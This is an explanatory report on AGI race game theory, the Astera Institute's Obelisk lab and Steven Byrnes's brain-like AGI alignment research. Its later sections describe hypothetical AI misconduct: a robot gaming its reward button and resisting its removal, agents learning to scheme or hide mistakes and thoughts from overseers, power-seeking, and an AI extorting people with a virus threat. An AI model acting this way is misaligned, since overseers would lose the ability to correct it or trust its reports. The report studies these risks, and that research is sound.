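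Aldana is too optimistic about Chicken. He writes that a rational country should expect to cooperate, because a clash is the worst result for both. But a country does best by cheating if it is confident its rival will comply, so mutual compliance is not stable in this game either. He thinks Chicken will be rare in AI development anyway, since countries have many chances to coordinate over time. A bigger limitation is that he assumes each country knows the other's preferences and behaviour perfectly. Governments often cannot tell what a rival is building, which is a large part of why arms races are hard to stop.

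Worley's entry, *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, proposes that AGI developers form a self-regulatory organisation, a body that the members of an industry set up to police themselves, as American doctors and lawyers have done. To show why they would need one, he imagines two companies that each spend $585 billion. If one wins, it makes a profit of $175 billion and the other loses its whole investment, while a tie gives each $87.5 billion. Both can promise to cooperate and aim for a tie, but either can race in secret. The table gives one company's profit or loss, in billions of dollars.

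| | The other cooperates | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | +87.5 | −585 |
| It races | +175 | +87.5 |

Each company makes more profit by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, they tie and make the same profit as they would by cooperating, so the harm falls on everyone else, who would have to live with an AGI built in a hurry. Worley's organisation would discourage racing through inspections, contractual fines, public shaming, shared discoveries, and the compulsory shutdown of any AGI built in breach of the rules.

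He calculates that the penalties would have to exceed $380 billion if each company thinks its rival is as likely to race as to cooperate. A company that is sure its rival will race has $672.5 billion to gain by racing too, so a $380 billion penalty would not stop it. If it trusts its rival to cooperate, a penalty is still necessary, but any amount above $87.5 billion is enough.

Worley's dollar figures are unrealistic. He derives them from a combined G20 output of $64 billion a year, but the United States alone produces more than $20 trillion, so he evidently wrote billions where he meant trillions. Correcting this would multiply every figure by a thousand, and no company could spend $585 trillion. The argument still holds because it depends on how the companies rank the possible results, which the correction does not change.

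Worley acknowledged a more practical problem with his proposal, which was that companies had little reason to join. Industries usually regulate themselves when they fear that the government will otherwise do it, and in 2018 the public was not pressing for laws on AGI. This puts Worley at odds with GoodAI, because his organisation would need the threat of heavy regulation to attract any members, while GoodAI's workshop reports treat such regulation as a danger to avoid. He also admitted that the organisation might give a false impression of progress or shut out qualified researchers, and that it would need an intergovernmental partner to deal with armies.

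### What came of the round

GoodAI invited the winners to a conference on human-level AI that it co-organised in Prague in August 2018. Five of them joined a panel there with people from the United Nations, the American military research agency DARPA and the chip company Nvidia. Yampolskiy also invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on superintelligence, which he was involved with.

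At least one entry became an article there. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) is a revised and retitled version of Turchin and Denkenberger's prize entry, with Brian Patrick Green as a third author. Worley's *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* refers to "this special issue", so he also meant to contribute, but the latest version, from November 2018, is a preprint that no journal had reviewed. Aldana published his essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*. He credits a seminar on the global politics of AI with introducing him to the subject, so GoodAI probably rewarded his work without prompting it.

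The promised follow-up round seems never to have happened. GoodAI's results page lists only the gradual-learning round of 2017 and the race round of 2018. Rosa had also said the gradual-learning round would continue in 2018, but the page has no results for that either. Without the follow-up, nobody tested the winning ideas as the judges had recommended.

On 28 September 2018 GoodAI published its own roadmap of the race. Its three scenarios, with the imaginary company now named C1, run as follows:

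- C1 builds an AGI while others are close behind, becomes anxious, and deploys it before the safety work is finished. It loses control. If the AGI improves itself too fast, humanity cannot recover. If it improves more slowly, C1 and others form an emergency alliance and may bring it back under control.
- Developers take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. They may end up joining a worldwide body, which GoodAI calls "United AI", and building AGI together. Or they may work in secret, which could lead to a monopoly or to several rival AGIs and possibly a war between them.
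- Narrow AI develops gradually into AGI. Society has time to adapt, and an alliance formed to regulate narrow AI becomes a place where future AGI developers learn to trust one another.

GoodAI concluded that cooperation is one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes, and that finding the right incentives to cooperate "remains one of the biggest challenges". GoodAI had set up the competition to solve that problem. The roadmap mentions the prize entries only near the end, and they do not seem to have shaped its scenarios much. GoodAI had already shown a roadmap about a company called C1 at the Prague workshop, more than a year earlier.

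The roadmap is good at showing how one decision made out of fear can lead to another. It gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how likely the emergency alliance is. In the second and third scenarios, the outcome depends mostly on what the AGI's owners want to do with it, which assumes that the AGI will do what they want.

### The case against talking about a race

Two participants in the Tokyo workshop soon raised a different objection. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that describing AI development as a race is itself risky, whether or not a race is under way. This description may encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely. They accept that it partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI, but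 they want researchers to look for descriptions that encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

The prize entries help explain how talk could have this effect. In Aldana's theory, countries act on the benefits and harms they perceive. Suppose the United States and China both prefer a shared safety agreement to anything else, as in a Stag Hunt. If politicians on each side keep saying the winner will rule the world, each government may come to value winning alone more, or expect the other to cheat. The agreement then becomes much harder to reach, even though the technology hasn't changed.

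Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both GoodAI's report on the Prague workshop, published on 2 November 2017, and the paper with Cave, dated 15 November. The report said that the first developer's advantage "will be decisive". The two are compatible, since someone can believe both that a race is a serious danger and that careless talk will bring it closer. But the later paper gives reason to avoid stating the winner-takes-all assumption as confidently as the report does.

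GoodAI's texts answer the objection only in part. Besides warning against scaremongering, the Tokyo report suggests that a positive approach may motivate developers better in the long run. Its direct reply is that if a race is already taking place, refusing to discuss it will achieve nothing. This is a good argument for discussing the race among experts, but a weaker defence of a worldwide competition with "race" in its title, which presented AI to a large audience in those terms. GoodAI dropped the word "avoidance" from the title after Tokyo but kept "race".

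Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of a race would lead to carelessness and conflict, while GoodAI worried that alarm would bring too much regulation. Prominent technology figures in the United States have since used the race to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how they promoted the idea of a race with China. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen used the fear of a Chinese victory in an essay against AI safety regulation.

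## What was Obelisk, and what did it try to build?

Obelisk was the AGI lab of the Astera Institute, which Jed McCaleb founded in 2020. McCaleb had earlier co-founded the organisation behind Stellar, an open-source payment network, and he also founded Vast, which is building a commercial space station. Astera's *Team* page lists the biologist Seemay Chou as co-founder, responsible for the foundation side, and McCaleb as chief executive of Obelisk. He ran the lab until February 2026, when he announced a new head in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026).

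Astera is a private foundation, and Obelisk seems to have been part of it, not a separate company. Like GoodAI, Obelisk had no investors to satisfy. In May 2024, Astera told job applicants that having no outside funding meant "no pressure to chase trends or make products". It also offered them the use of a cluster of computers with Nvidia chips but did not state its size, so it is hard to compare Obelisk's resources with those of the big AI companies.

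In March 2025 Obelisk had four researchers, six engineers and a manager, McCaleb. Miguel, the head of engineering, had led teams at Google and Microsoft.

### The neuroscientist and the lab

Randall O'Reilly, whose Leabra model was in the 2020 survey of AGI projects, became a senior scientist at Astera in 2021 and gave up his full professorship at the University of California, Davis, in 2023, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (O'Reilly, 2025). Astera also put $480,000 into a project he worked on with Karen Zito on how brain connections change in response to errors. But he is not on Obelisk's March 2025 staff list, so by then he was probably working alongside the lab rather than in it.

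He had some background in safety. His CV lists the 2017 paper that evidently led to Leabra's "active" rating, and a share in a $25,000 grant to study whether the motivations of brain-like systems would remain stable. None of the journal papers he lists from his years at Astera is about AGI safety.

O'Reilly's main contribution to Obelisk was Axon, the successor to Leabra. Axon simulates neurons that communicate in short pulses called spikes, as real neurons do. O'Reilly credits McCaleb as an active contributor to its simulations and thanks Miguel and three other Obelisk members.

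Axon is an attempt to explain how a brain could do something like backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to find out how much each connection contributed to it. Many scientists have doubted that a brain could do this. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that it can, in roughly these steps:

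1. The network predicts what will happen next, such as where a ball will land.
2. About a tenth of a second later the real outcome arrives and changes the activity of some neurons.
3. This change spreads through the network, because its connections run in both directions.
4. Connections get stronger where activity has risen and weaker where it has fallen.

The change over time serves as the error signal, so the brain does not need separate neurons to represent errors. O'Reilly cites an experiment on living neurons outside the body. The connection between neurons strengthened when researchers raised the stimulation rate from 25 to 50 pulses a second, and weakened when they lowered it from 50 to 25. A steady 50 had no lasting effect, although it should have strengthened the connection most under the older theory that neurons strengthen their connections by firing together.

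O'Reilly concludes that only his theory explains how this part of the brain learns, a claim he calls deliberately provocative. The experiment supports his rule for single connections, but it does not show whether a large network following the rule would learn as well as one trained by ordinary backpropagation, which an AGI lab would need to know.

Kevin McKee, a former postdoctoral researcher under O'Reilly, joined Obelisk in 2022 and built parts for an Axon agent. According to his 2026 résumé, he also compared new spiking designs with the best existing algorithms. The results do not seem to be public.

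In 2024 McKee began leading a different prototype. In his 2025 résumé, he calls it "Fluid" and describes it as combining neural networks, a memory for past episodes, and cellular automata (grids of cells that each follow simple rules based on their neighbours). He led five engineers and two researchers on it, which would have been most of the lab. Apart from O'Reilly's, Obelisk's experiments from this period used conventional networks. The lab seems to have started with a fairly close imitation of the brain and then moved to a looser one, though neither McKee nor Astera has explained why.

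### Learning without forgetting

From at least May 2024, Astera gave Obelisk three research problems. One was how an agent can keep adapting to a changing world. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned to clean a kitchen and then moves to a workshop. A neural network stores both skills in the same connections, so training it to clean up sawdust can ruin its ability to remove grease. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to train on old and new tasks together, but a robot that works for years cannot keep retraining on every task it has ever done.

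This is close to the "gradual learning" that GoodAI pursued. Obelisk's closest published work was on memory. A November 2025 preprint, with Yicong Zheng as first author, compares two ways of handling a long history. According to its title, searching the history with a goal in mind works better than compressing it before knowing what will matter. Searching this way helps an agent recall facts, but it does not by itself protect a skill from being overwritten.

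### Rare rewards

Another problem was how an agent can tell which of its actions earned a reward. Imagine a game in which an agent picks up a key, wanders about, and opens a treasure chest 197 steps later. The chest is the only reward. Most learning agents discount later rewards, commonly by multiplying them by 0.99 for every step of delay. When the agent picks up the key, the chest is therefore worth only

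0.99^197 ≈ 0.14

of its full value. A pointless step to the left just before the agent opens the chest gets credit for 0.99 of it.

Over many attempts, the agent can learn that the key mattered and the step left didn't, because it will sometimes reach the chest without stepping left but will never open it without the key. When rewards are rare, though, it has few successes to compare. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases the value at the key to 0.82, but all 197 actions then get nearly the same credit, which still doesn't separate the ones that mattered from the rest.

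The agent also has to find the chest. If the route requires ten correct choices in a row from four options each, random movement will succeed about once in a million attempts. McKee (2025), in *Meta-Learning to Explore via Memory Density Feedback*, addressed this by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar places. The agent compares each observation with all its memories, and the reward is larger the further the observation is from similar ones. The agent also receives this novelty score as an input, so if the score starts to fall, it can turn round during the same attempt, without more training.

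Novelty can be a faulty reward too. McKee describes a known failure in which agents that seek out whatever they cannot predict may get stuck watching random noise, such as television static, much as the cleaning robot stares at a blank wall. His own method should avoid this problem, because static becomes familiar once the agent has stored enough of it. But he acknowledges that methods like his can lead to superficial exploration in a world that changes at random, where almost everything looks new.

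McKee tested the agent in a fixed maze, in mazes that changed with every attempt, and in a larger maze without restarts. In the blog post *Learning to Explore Smarter and Faster*, McKee reports that the agent learned to explore new areas and return to neglected ones, although it could see only its own coordinates. Better exploration solves only part of the problem, since an agent that finds the chest must still work out that the key was what mattered.

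### Planning

The last problem was planning. Obelisk wanted to know how an agent could come up with the high-level steps in a plan itself, although programmers can also give an AI a list of them. Someone going on holiday, for example, thinks of steps such as "pack", "get to the airport" and "board the plane", not of thousands of muscle movements.

*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), by Thomas Miconi, McKee, Zheng and McCaleb, reports the Obelisk team's most detailed published experiment on planning. They put an agent in a simple grid world where zombies hurt it, it earns points for killing cows, and "angels" kill any zombie they touch. In the test, four zombies roam around the agent, with angels in one closed room and a cow in another. The agent can find a single-use block that will either kill one zombie or break down one door. The best plan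 is to free the angels, who can then kill all the zombies for a total of 8 points.

The agent had never seen zombies, angels and these blocks together in training, so it could not have memorised the plan. It had met them in smaller combinations and could work out what would happen. It rehearsed three times in a "world model", a separate network that had learned to predict the result of each action, before making its one real attempt.

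To teach the agent to use its rehearsals, the team generated random tasks and kept those on which the agent improved most between its first rehearsal and its final attempt. This steered training away from tasks the agent could solve without rehearsing.

In the test, the agent rarely freed the angels in its first rehearsal but freed them much more often in later ones. Its score still levelled off well below 8. The main weakness was the world model. When the agent rehearsed in an exact copy of the game, it opened the right door about 85% of the time.

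The team also checked whether the rehearsals caused the final choice. They changed the points the agent received in rehearsal when an angel killed a zombie, and recorded how often it freed the angels in the real attempt.

| Points in rehearsal for each zombie an angel killed | Real attempts in which the agent freed the angels |
|---|---|
| +2 (normal) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

This is good evidence that the agent used what it learned in rehearsal. The 61% is not necessarily a mistake, because freeing the angels gets rid of the zombies even when it earns nothing. The 25% is harder to justify and suggests that habits from training still had some influence on the agent.

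But the experiment does little to explain how higher-level planning arises. The researchers set the number of rehearsals at three and chose how long each would last. During training they also let the agent rehearse in the real game instead of in the world model. The agent planned one small move at a time and never had to invent a larger step such as "free the angels".

### Measuring progress

Obelisk said it measured progress by building tasks at which people did much better than the best AI. These were reinforcement learning tasks, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2024 Obelisk was making them in Minetest, an open-source game engine for worlds made of blocks. Researchers elsewhere chose the same engine for Craftium, a public platform for training agents, partly because they could easily change the rules of its worlds.

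The method makes sense for a lab looking for ideas that mainstream AI has missed, since a task that existing systems already do well will not reveal any. But people who play such a game already know what doors, keys and monsters are. They may beat an AI because they learn better or because they started with more knowledge, and the designers cannot tell which from a score unless they make the game equally unfamiliar to both. People's advantage may also disappear when another company releases a better model, even if Obelisk has learned nothing.

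Obelisk does not seem to have published any scores on its Minetest tasks. The grid-world experiment compared the agent with itself before and after rehearsal, and McKee designed his maze tests for comparison with earlier algorithms, so neither shows how close Obelisk had come to matching people.

McKee's two résumés list six preprints from the year ending in November 2025. The résumés include only papers he worked on, so the list may be incomplete.

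| Date | First author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | McKee | Simple networks for tasks that need memory |
| February 2025 | McKee | Selective attention in such networks |
| March 2025 | McKee | Exploration guided by novelty |
| March 2025 | Zheng, with O'Reilly as a co-author | How the brain's prefrontal cortex controls memory |
| March 2025 | Miconi | Rehearsing before acting |
| November 2025 | Zheng | Searching a long memory |

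Axon is the most substantial public software connected with the lab, and anyone can run its simulations in a web browser. Fluid's code does not seem to be public. Astera did not require Obelisk to publish, so the lab may have achieved more than these papers show, but outsiders cannot check.

### Are some routes to AGI safer?

Astera supported work outside the mainstream partly because, it says, studying natural intelligence might reveal principles that current AI lacks. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts and learns continuously from little data. Astera also thought that many researchers with unusual ideas would otherwise lack access to large computers.

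Astera also gave a safety reason, saying that building an AGI that does not destroy what people care about "will require diverse solutions" and that it expected some routes to be safer than others. Its argument for exploring is better than Rosa's argument for reaching AGI first, because learning that a brain-like design is dangerous would be useful, as long as other developers heard about it and acted on it.

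To show that one route is safer, researchers would have to compare systems of similar ability, since a weak AI may be harmless only because it can't do much. They could give a brain-like robot and a conventional one the same faulty cleaning reward and count how often each goes to stare at the wall. If the brain-like robot did so less often, and the difference remained as both became more capable, that would be real evidence. It would be stronger if the result held for other faulty rewards and for robots that could cheat unnoticed.

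AI designs can also be compared by how easily people can see what an AI is about to do. Obelisk's grid-world agent does well on this measure, because researchers could replay its rehearsals and see it consider opening the door. But this comes from making the agent rehearse explicitly, which a design with no connection to neuroscience could also do. Full rehearsals take a lot of computing power, so the team also wanted to find more efficient ways of "thinking", which might be harder to read.

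Progress on Obelisk's own research problems could make an AI less safe. Developers can test a conventional model and then stop training it, which leaves its basic design and connections as they were when tested. An agent that never stops learning may behave differently a month after the test. In September 2025, Astera's *AI Researcher (Expert)* advertisement asked for agents that could improve themselves without explicit retraining and adapt their own goals. It did not mention safety, although the 2024 advertisement had described Obelisk's mission as producing AGI "in a safe, socially beneficial way". A job advertisement is weak evidence of how a lab works, but an agent that changes its own goals is especially difficult to keep aligned.

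Astera had reason to ask how the safety of brain-like AI compares with that of conventional AI, but none of Obelisk's published experiments up to the end of 2025 seems to have compared them. Byrnes worked on the question more directly than any other researcher at Astera, and he approached it through theory.

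## What alignment research did Steven Byrnes do at Astera?

Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist. According to The Org's *Steven Byrnes*, he earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, did applied physics research at Harvard, and worked at the engineering firm Draper from October 2015 to February 2021. After his period on grants, he became a research fellow at Astera in August 2022. In a 2023 talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he said he lived near Boston and worked for Astera remotely. In September 2026 he still listed Astera as his employer.

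By May 2022 Byrnes had finished the first version of his series on using brain-like AGI safely, so at Astera he has revised it and worked on the problems it left open.

He sets out his reasons for studying brain-like AGI in *My AGI safety research* (2025). He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm in and around the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Nobody knows how this algorithm works, but he expects someone to recreate it eventually. Early versions would earn money and be weak enough for people to control. With later versions, people would depend on the AI having good motives, and he expects its motives to be dangerous unless someone first invents a way to prevent that.

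### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part has to learn before it becomes useful. The Learning Subsystem, which consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, does have to learn. Its signals are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and they improve with experience, like the outputs of a neural network trained from random weights. He calls this "learning from scratch". He originally estimated that the Learning Subsystem makes up 96% of the brain's volume. According to the changelog of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he lowered the figure to more than 90% in July 2024, after deciding he had included too much.

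The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It works from birth and supplies inborn reflexes and drives. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. The Steering Subsystem can change during life, but only in narrow ways. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a program that keeps a tally.

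This division differs from the one between nature and nurture. Genes still specify the learning algorithm and the broad wiring of the Learning Subsystem. An animal can also learn from its own inborn drives. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird learns to produce it by trial and error, and most people would call the resulting song instinctive.

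Learning from scratch makes it hard to choose an AGI's goals. Suppose its programmers want it to cure Alzheimer's disease. They can't simply write a line of code that refers to the AGI's idea of Alzheimer's, because that idea will be somewhere in a huge, unlabelled body of knowledge that the AGI has built up for itself, and early in training the idea won't exist at all. Byrnes points out that evolution had the same problem. It could not make people want "many descendants" directly, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent that idea.

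### From reward to plans

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes compares a brain-like AGI to "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The actor proposes what to do, the critic predicts how rewarding it will be, and a model of the world lets the system consider actions before trying them. His version of the brain works roughly like this:

1. A thought generator, mainly in the cortex, proposes a thought. It might be a plan, such as going to the kitchen for some bread.
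2. Learned circuits called Thought Assessors predict how the Steering Subsystem will react. One predicts overall reward, and others predict particular reactions such as goosebumps or tears.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with information of its own, such as whether the body is in pain. If the thought scores well, the person keeps thinking it or acts on it. Otherwise the thought generator tries another.
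4. When the outcome arrives, the Steering Subsystem's actual reaction corrects the assessors.

There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, according to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk. The researcher who wrote it had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. Byrnes calls the overall score "valence". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that people do something voluntarily only if the idea of doing it has positive valence. Turning towards a loud bang is involuntary, because a person does it whether or not it has ever been worthwhile.

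The last step is where an AGI could acquire the wrong goal. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot presses a button after each good job, and every press gives the robot a reward of 1. The robot's assessor predicts how much reward follows a press. If the learning rate is 0.5, each press removes half of the remaining error:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.5 × (reward − old prediction)

| Press | Prediction before | Error | Prediction after |
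|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After a few more presses the prediction is close to 1. Suppose the owner notices a clean floor only half the time. The robot then predicts a reward of about 0.5 on average for a clean floor, so it values a clean floor less than a press. Because the robot has a model of the world, it can work out that taking the button from the kitchen drawer would lead to many presses, even if it has never touched the button. It starts planning to get the button pressed, and cleans only when that is the best way to get a press.

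In a 2025 post called *Reward Button Alignment*, Byrnes discussed a robot that wants its reward button to be pressed. The robot does good work for as long as its owner controls the button, so the product sells. Byrnes used this to explain why he doubts that companies will ever face immediate commercial pressure to do the most important alignment research. The owner of a weak robot can keep the button in a locked drawer, but a robot much cleverer than its owner might pick the lock or talk the owner into opening it, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the button away.

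### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes has had two ideas for a solution since at least 2022. In "controlled AGI", developers try to give the AI particular desires, such as wanting to obey them, follow the law or invent a better solar cell. For example, they might wait until it has learned the idea of obeying the law, find the network activity that represents this idea, and manually give that activity a high valence. In "social-instinct AGI", they work on the reward function instead. They would try to identify which inborn drives make people care about one another, build something similar into the AI, and let its desires develop from there.

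The problem with controlled AGI is that the AI keeps learning after its developers have chosen its desires. For example, an AI might like obeying the law and know about as much law as an ordinary citizen. A few years later, it might be able to find gaps in any statute and persuade legislators to change laws it dislikes. Its original idea of obedience didn't cover whether having a law rewritten counts as obeying it, and the AI may extend that idea in a way nobody wanted. Byrnes wrote two posts on this problem in 2025 and was still confused about it at the end of the year. He is also unnerved that such an AI would have a system of motives unlike that of any creature that has ever existed.

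Social-instinct AGI has the advantage that something like it has already worked, at least occasionally, since people have social instincts and a few of them turn out wise and kind. Byrnes argues more generally that if people can build a system that leads to a good future, AGIs that are sufficiently like people should be able to as well.

But people's instincts operate under conditions an AGI might not share. People think at about the same speed, live among others, and rarely have enough power to ignore everyone else. An AGI that thinks far faster and can copy itself could have a kind person's instincts and still behave like a dictator nobody dares to contradict. Byrnes thinks this is probably his biggest worry about the idea. The AGI would need human-like conditions for as long as it ran, and he doubts developers can provide them.

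This seems only to postpone the problem unless developers can identify which conditions matter. If the important condition is a balance of power, for example, they could perhaps run many AGIs that keep one another in check. If it is human-speed thinking, they would have to give up much of what makes AGI valuable, and a competitor could overtake them by removing the limit.

During 2025 Byrnes concluded that his two ideas are points on a spectrum. Developers can keep using reward to shape an AI's desires, or they can establish some desires early and then leave them alone. Too much shaping may produce an AI that cares only about reward, like the robot with its button, while too little leaves early mistakes uncorrected. He wrote that knowing this did not really help him, and he dislikes the whole spectrum.

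### How an instinct could respond to another person's feelings

To build social instincts into an AI, developers would need to know how those instincts work in people. Asterisk's essay describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The shame comes partly from the Steering Subsystem, which is inborn and cannot represent what a scientist is, so it is a puzzle how it can react to the situation.

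Byrnes proposes that the Thought Assessors connect the two. His best-developed example is laughter. He thinks the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. An assessor learns to predict this reaction from whatever the child is thinking. It keeps its connections to inputs that improve the prediction and loses its connections to useless ones. As the child's understanding grows, the assessor begins to respond to jokes and awkward silences. The inborn circuit receives only the prediction that laughter is coming, which it can use without representing what a joke is.

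In November 2024 Byrnes published *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch of how drives such as compassion and the wish to follow norms might work in the same way. In simplified form, suppose that Anna hears that her friend Tom has broken his arm:

1. Since infancy, Anna's brainstem has reacted to faces and voices. An assessor has learned to predict those reactions, so it now responds when she merely thinks about a person.
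2. Another assessor has learned to predict pain from her own injuries. Her idea of Tom's broken arm overlaps with her idea of breaking her own, so this assessor responds a little too.
3. Her Steering Subsystem receives both signals at once, while her own body is unhurt. An inborn circuit could treat this combination as a sign that somebody else is in pain, and make it unpleasant.

Anna then has a reason to help Tom, although no inborn circuit contains the idea of Tom or of a broken arm.

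Ordinary learning should destroy this mechanism. When Anna's assessor predicts pain and she feels none, her brain should correct the prediction. With the same learning rate as the robot's, a prediction of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 the next time, then to 0.2 and 0.1, until she no longer reacted to Tom's injuries. Byrnes had argued the month before, in *Against empathy-by-default*, that empathy does not arise automatically. Evolution must have added something that recognises these moments and protects the response, and developers who want a kind AGI would have to do the same.

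In posts from 2025, he described two social drives in more detail. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. It can weaken or fail when someone regards others as less than human, so copying it into an AGI would not guarantee that the AGI cared about everybody. "Approval Reward" makes people enjoy the approval of those they respect. His coworker Seth Herd found a serious mistake in an early draft of these posts, so Byrnes rethought and completely rewrote them.

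Byrnes thinks people underestimate how much society depends on the wish for approval. To most people, following the norms of those they respect simply feels right, rather than like a way to look good. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another writer argued that powerful AIs with rights and property might live peacefully under the law, since societies punish antisocial behaviour. Byrnes replied that this works among humans because only about 1% are sociopaths, who don't care about norms for their own sake. If nearly everyone were a sociopath, including the police and judges, few people would reliably enforce the law.

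He gave the example of an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a deadly virus, with a 40% chance of being caught. The other writer had cited the theory that rivals can usually find a bargain that leaves both better off than a fight. Here the bargain would be extortion, because people would pay the AI not to release the virus and it could come back five minutes later and demand more. The example is a good reason not to rely on law and bargaining alone, but it is a weaker argument against giving AIs rights, because the same AI might release the virus whether or not it could own property.

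### A field of reward function design

By the start of 2025 Byrnes thought more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, so he turned to alignment itself. He found it much harder, because questions about the brain are certain to have answers and scientists have often already done relevant experiments. The problem of aligning a brain-like AGI may have no solution, and there are no experiments on such an AGI to draw on, because none exists.

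Byrnes imagines that the future builders of brain-like AGI will have a place in their code for a reward function and won't know what to put there. At first they will try something obvious, switch the AI off when it misbehaves, and try again, as researchers do now. This stops working once a misbehaving AI can resist being switched off. Byrnes hopes that developers who notice the danger in time will look for a better reward function in the published research, and he wants them to find something there.

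In one of his 2025 posts, Byrnes replied to "The Era of Experience", a book chapter by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect the next advances to come from AIs that learn mainly from their own experience rather than human data. Byrnes argued that their proposal has an unsolved alignment problem. An AI that learns by pursuing reward needs a reward that still leads to good behaviour when the AI is clever enough to find every loophole, and nobody, including him, knows how to write one.

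In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argued more specifically that an AI will learn to scheme if its reward depends only on what it visibly does. If the cleaning robot loses a point whenever its owner sees it break a vase, it can keep its points by being careful or by hiding the pieces. Better surveillance closes off some hiding places but still rewards the robot for finding the others. The human reward system seems to respond also to what a person is thinking, since someone can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover. In Byrnes's model, the Thought Assessors make this possible.

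An AI with a similar reward would need some way to connect its thoughts to the reward function. Training could then teach the AI to disguise its thoughts as well as its actions, so many safety researchers oppose training an AI on the output of tools that read its thoughts. In February 2026 Byrnes published a "highly contingent" defence of the practice.

He ended 2025 by calling for a field of reward function design, and published a companion post with a glossary of terms he had coined or started using that year. He then revised the whole series. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes the changes, which include a fuller reply to people who think LLMs have solved the problem and a new account of when an AI will seek power. He thinks an AI will do so if it cares about the distant future, because it has time to benefit from money and influence. Developers could try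 to build an AI without such preferences, but he expects it to achieve little and lose out to a competitor's more ambitious AI.

In the new conclusion to the series, Byrnes makes reward function design a priority, along with finding out how human social instincts work. He planned to ask directly in 2026 what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do, a question he had not been able to answer. In July he published long notes on alignment through human-like social drives.

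### Objections from neuroscience

Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree with him that most of the brain learns from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, his colleague at Astera, has endorsed the idea for the cortex. Byrnes expects Jeff Hawkins of Numenta and Dileep George, whom Astera hired in 2026 to lead its AGI work, to agree with most of it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, because they think the cortex evolved specialised abilities.

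One way to test Byrnes's account is to study newborn babies. If he is right, any useful behavior they haven't learned must come from outside the cortex. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who conclude that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. For decades researchers have disagreed about whether a newborn who sticks out its tongue at an adult is imitating the adult or just reacting to something interesting. Babies may also have begun learning in the womb.

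Byrnes's most specific argument concerns the cerebellum, which contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, about 8 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every six granule cells. Even if it did nothing else, it could not specify each cell's connections separately. If the fine wiring is random, the rest of the circuit has to learn what the mixed signals mean before it can use them. But the calculation does not rule out a compact rule that produces useful wiring, in the way a short program can draw an elaborate pattern.

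In the comments under Byrnes's post, a reader who knew the neuroscience well pressed this point, arguing that evolution should favor giving animals a head start and seems to have done so. In animals that have never opened their eyes, neurons in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, bursts of activity that cross the eye before it opens and could serve as practice images. The reader answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes.

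This answer supports Byrnes's claim, because it suggests that the cortex was learning before birth. But it also makes the claim harder to test, since he can explain an ability present at birth as something learned in the womb. The reader also asked when the brain "starts". Neurons grow, connect and respond to activity at the same time, so there may be no moment when the wiring is in place but learning hasn't begun. Byrnes replied that what matters for AGI is whether a program that does what the cortex does could learn from scratch. The reader accepted that this was conceivable but doubted that the biological cortex works that way.

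The reader's doubt may not matter much for alignment. If evolution gave the cortex some useful wiring at birth, Byrnes would be wrong about the brain, but developers would still have to influence an AGI that had learned its most important ideas for itself. It would be a bigger problem for his research if evolution had placed human kindness in the cortex, because researchers who studied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would then miss it.

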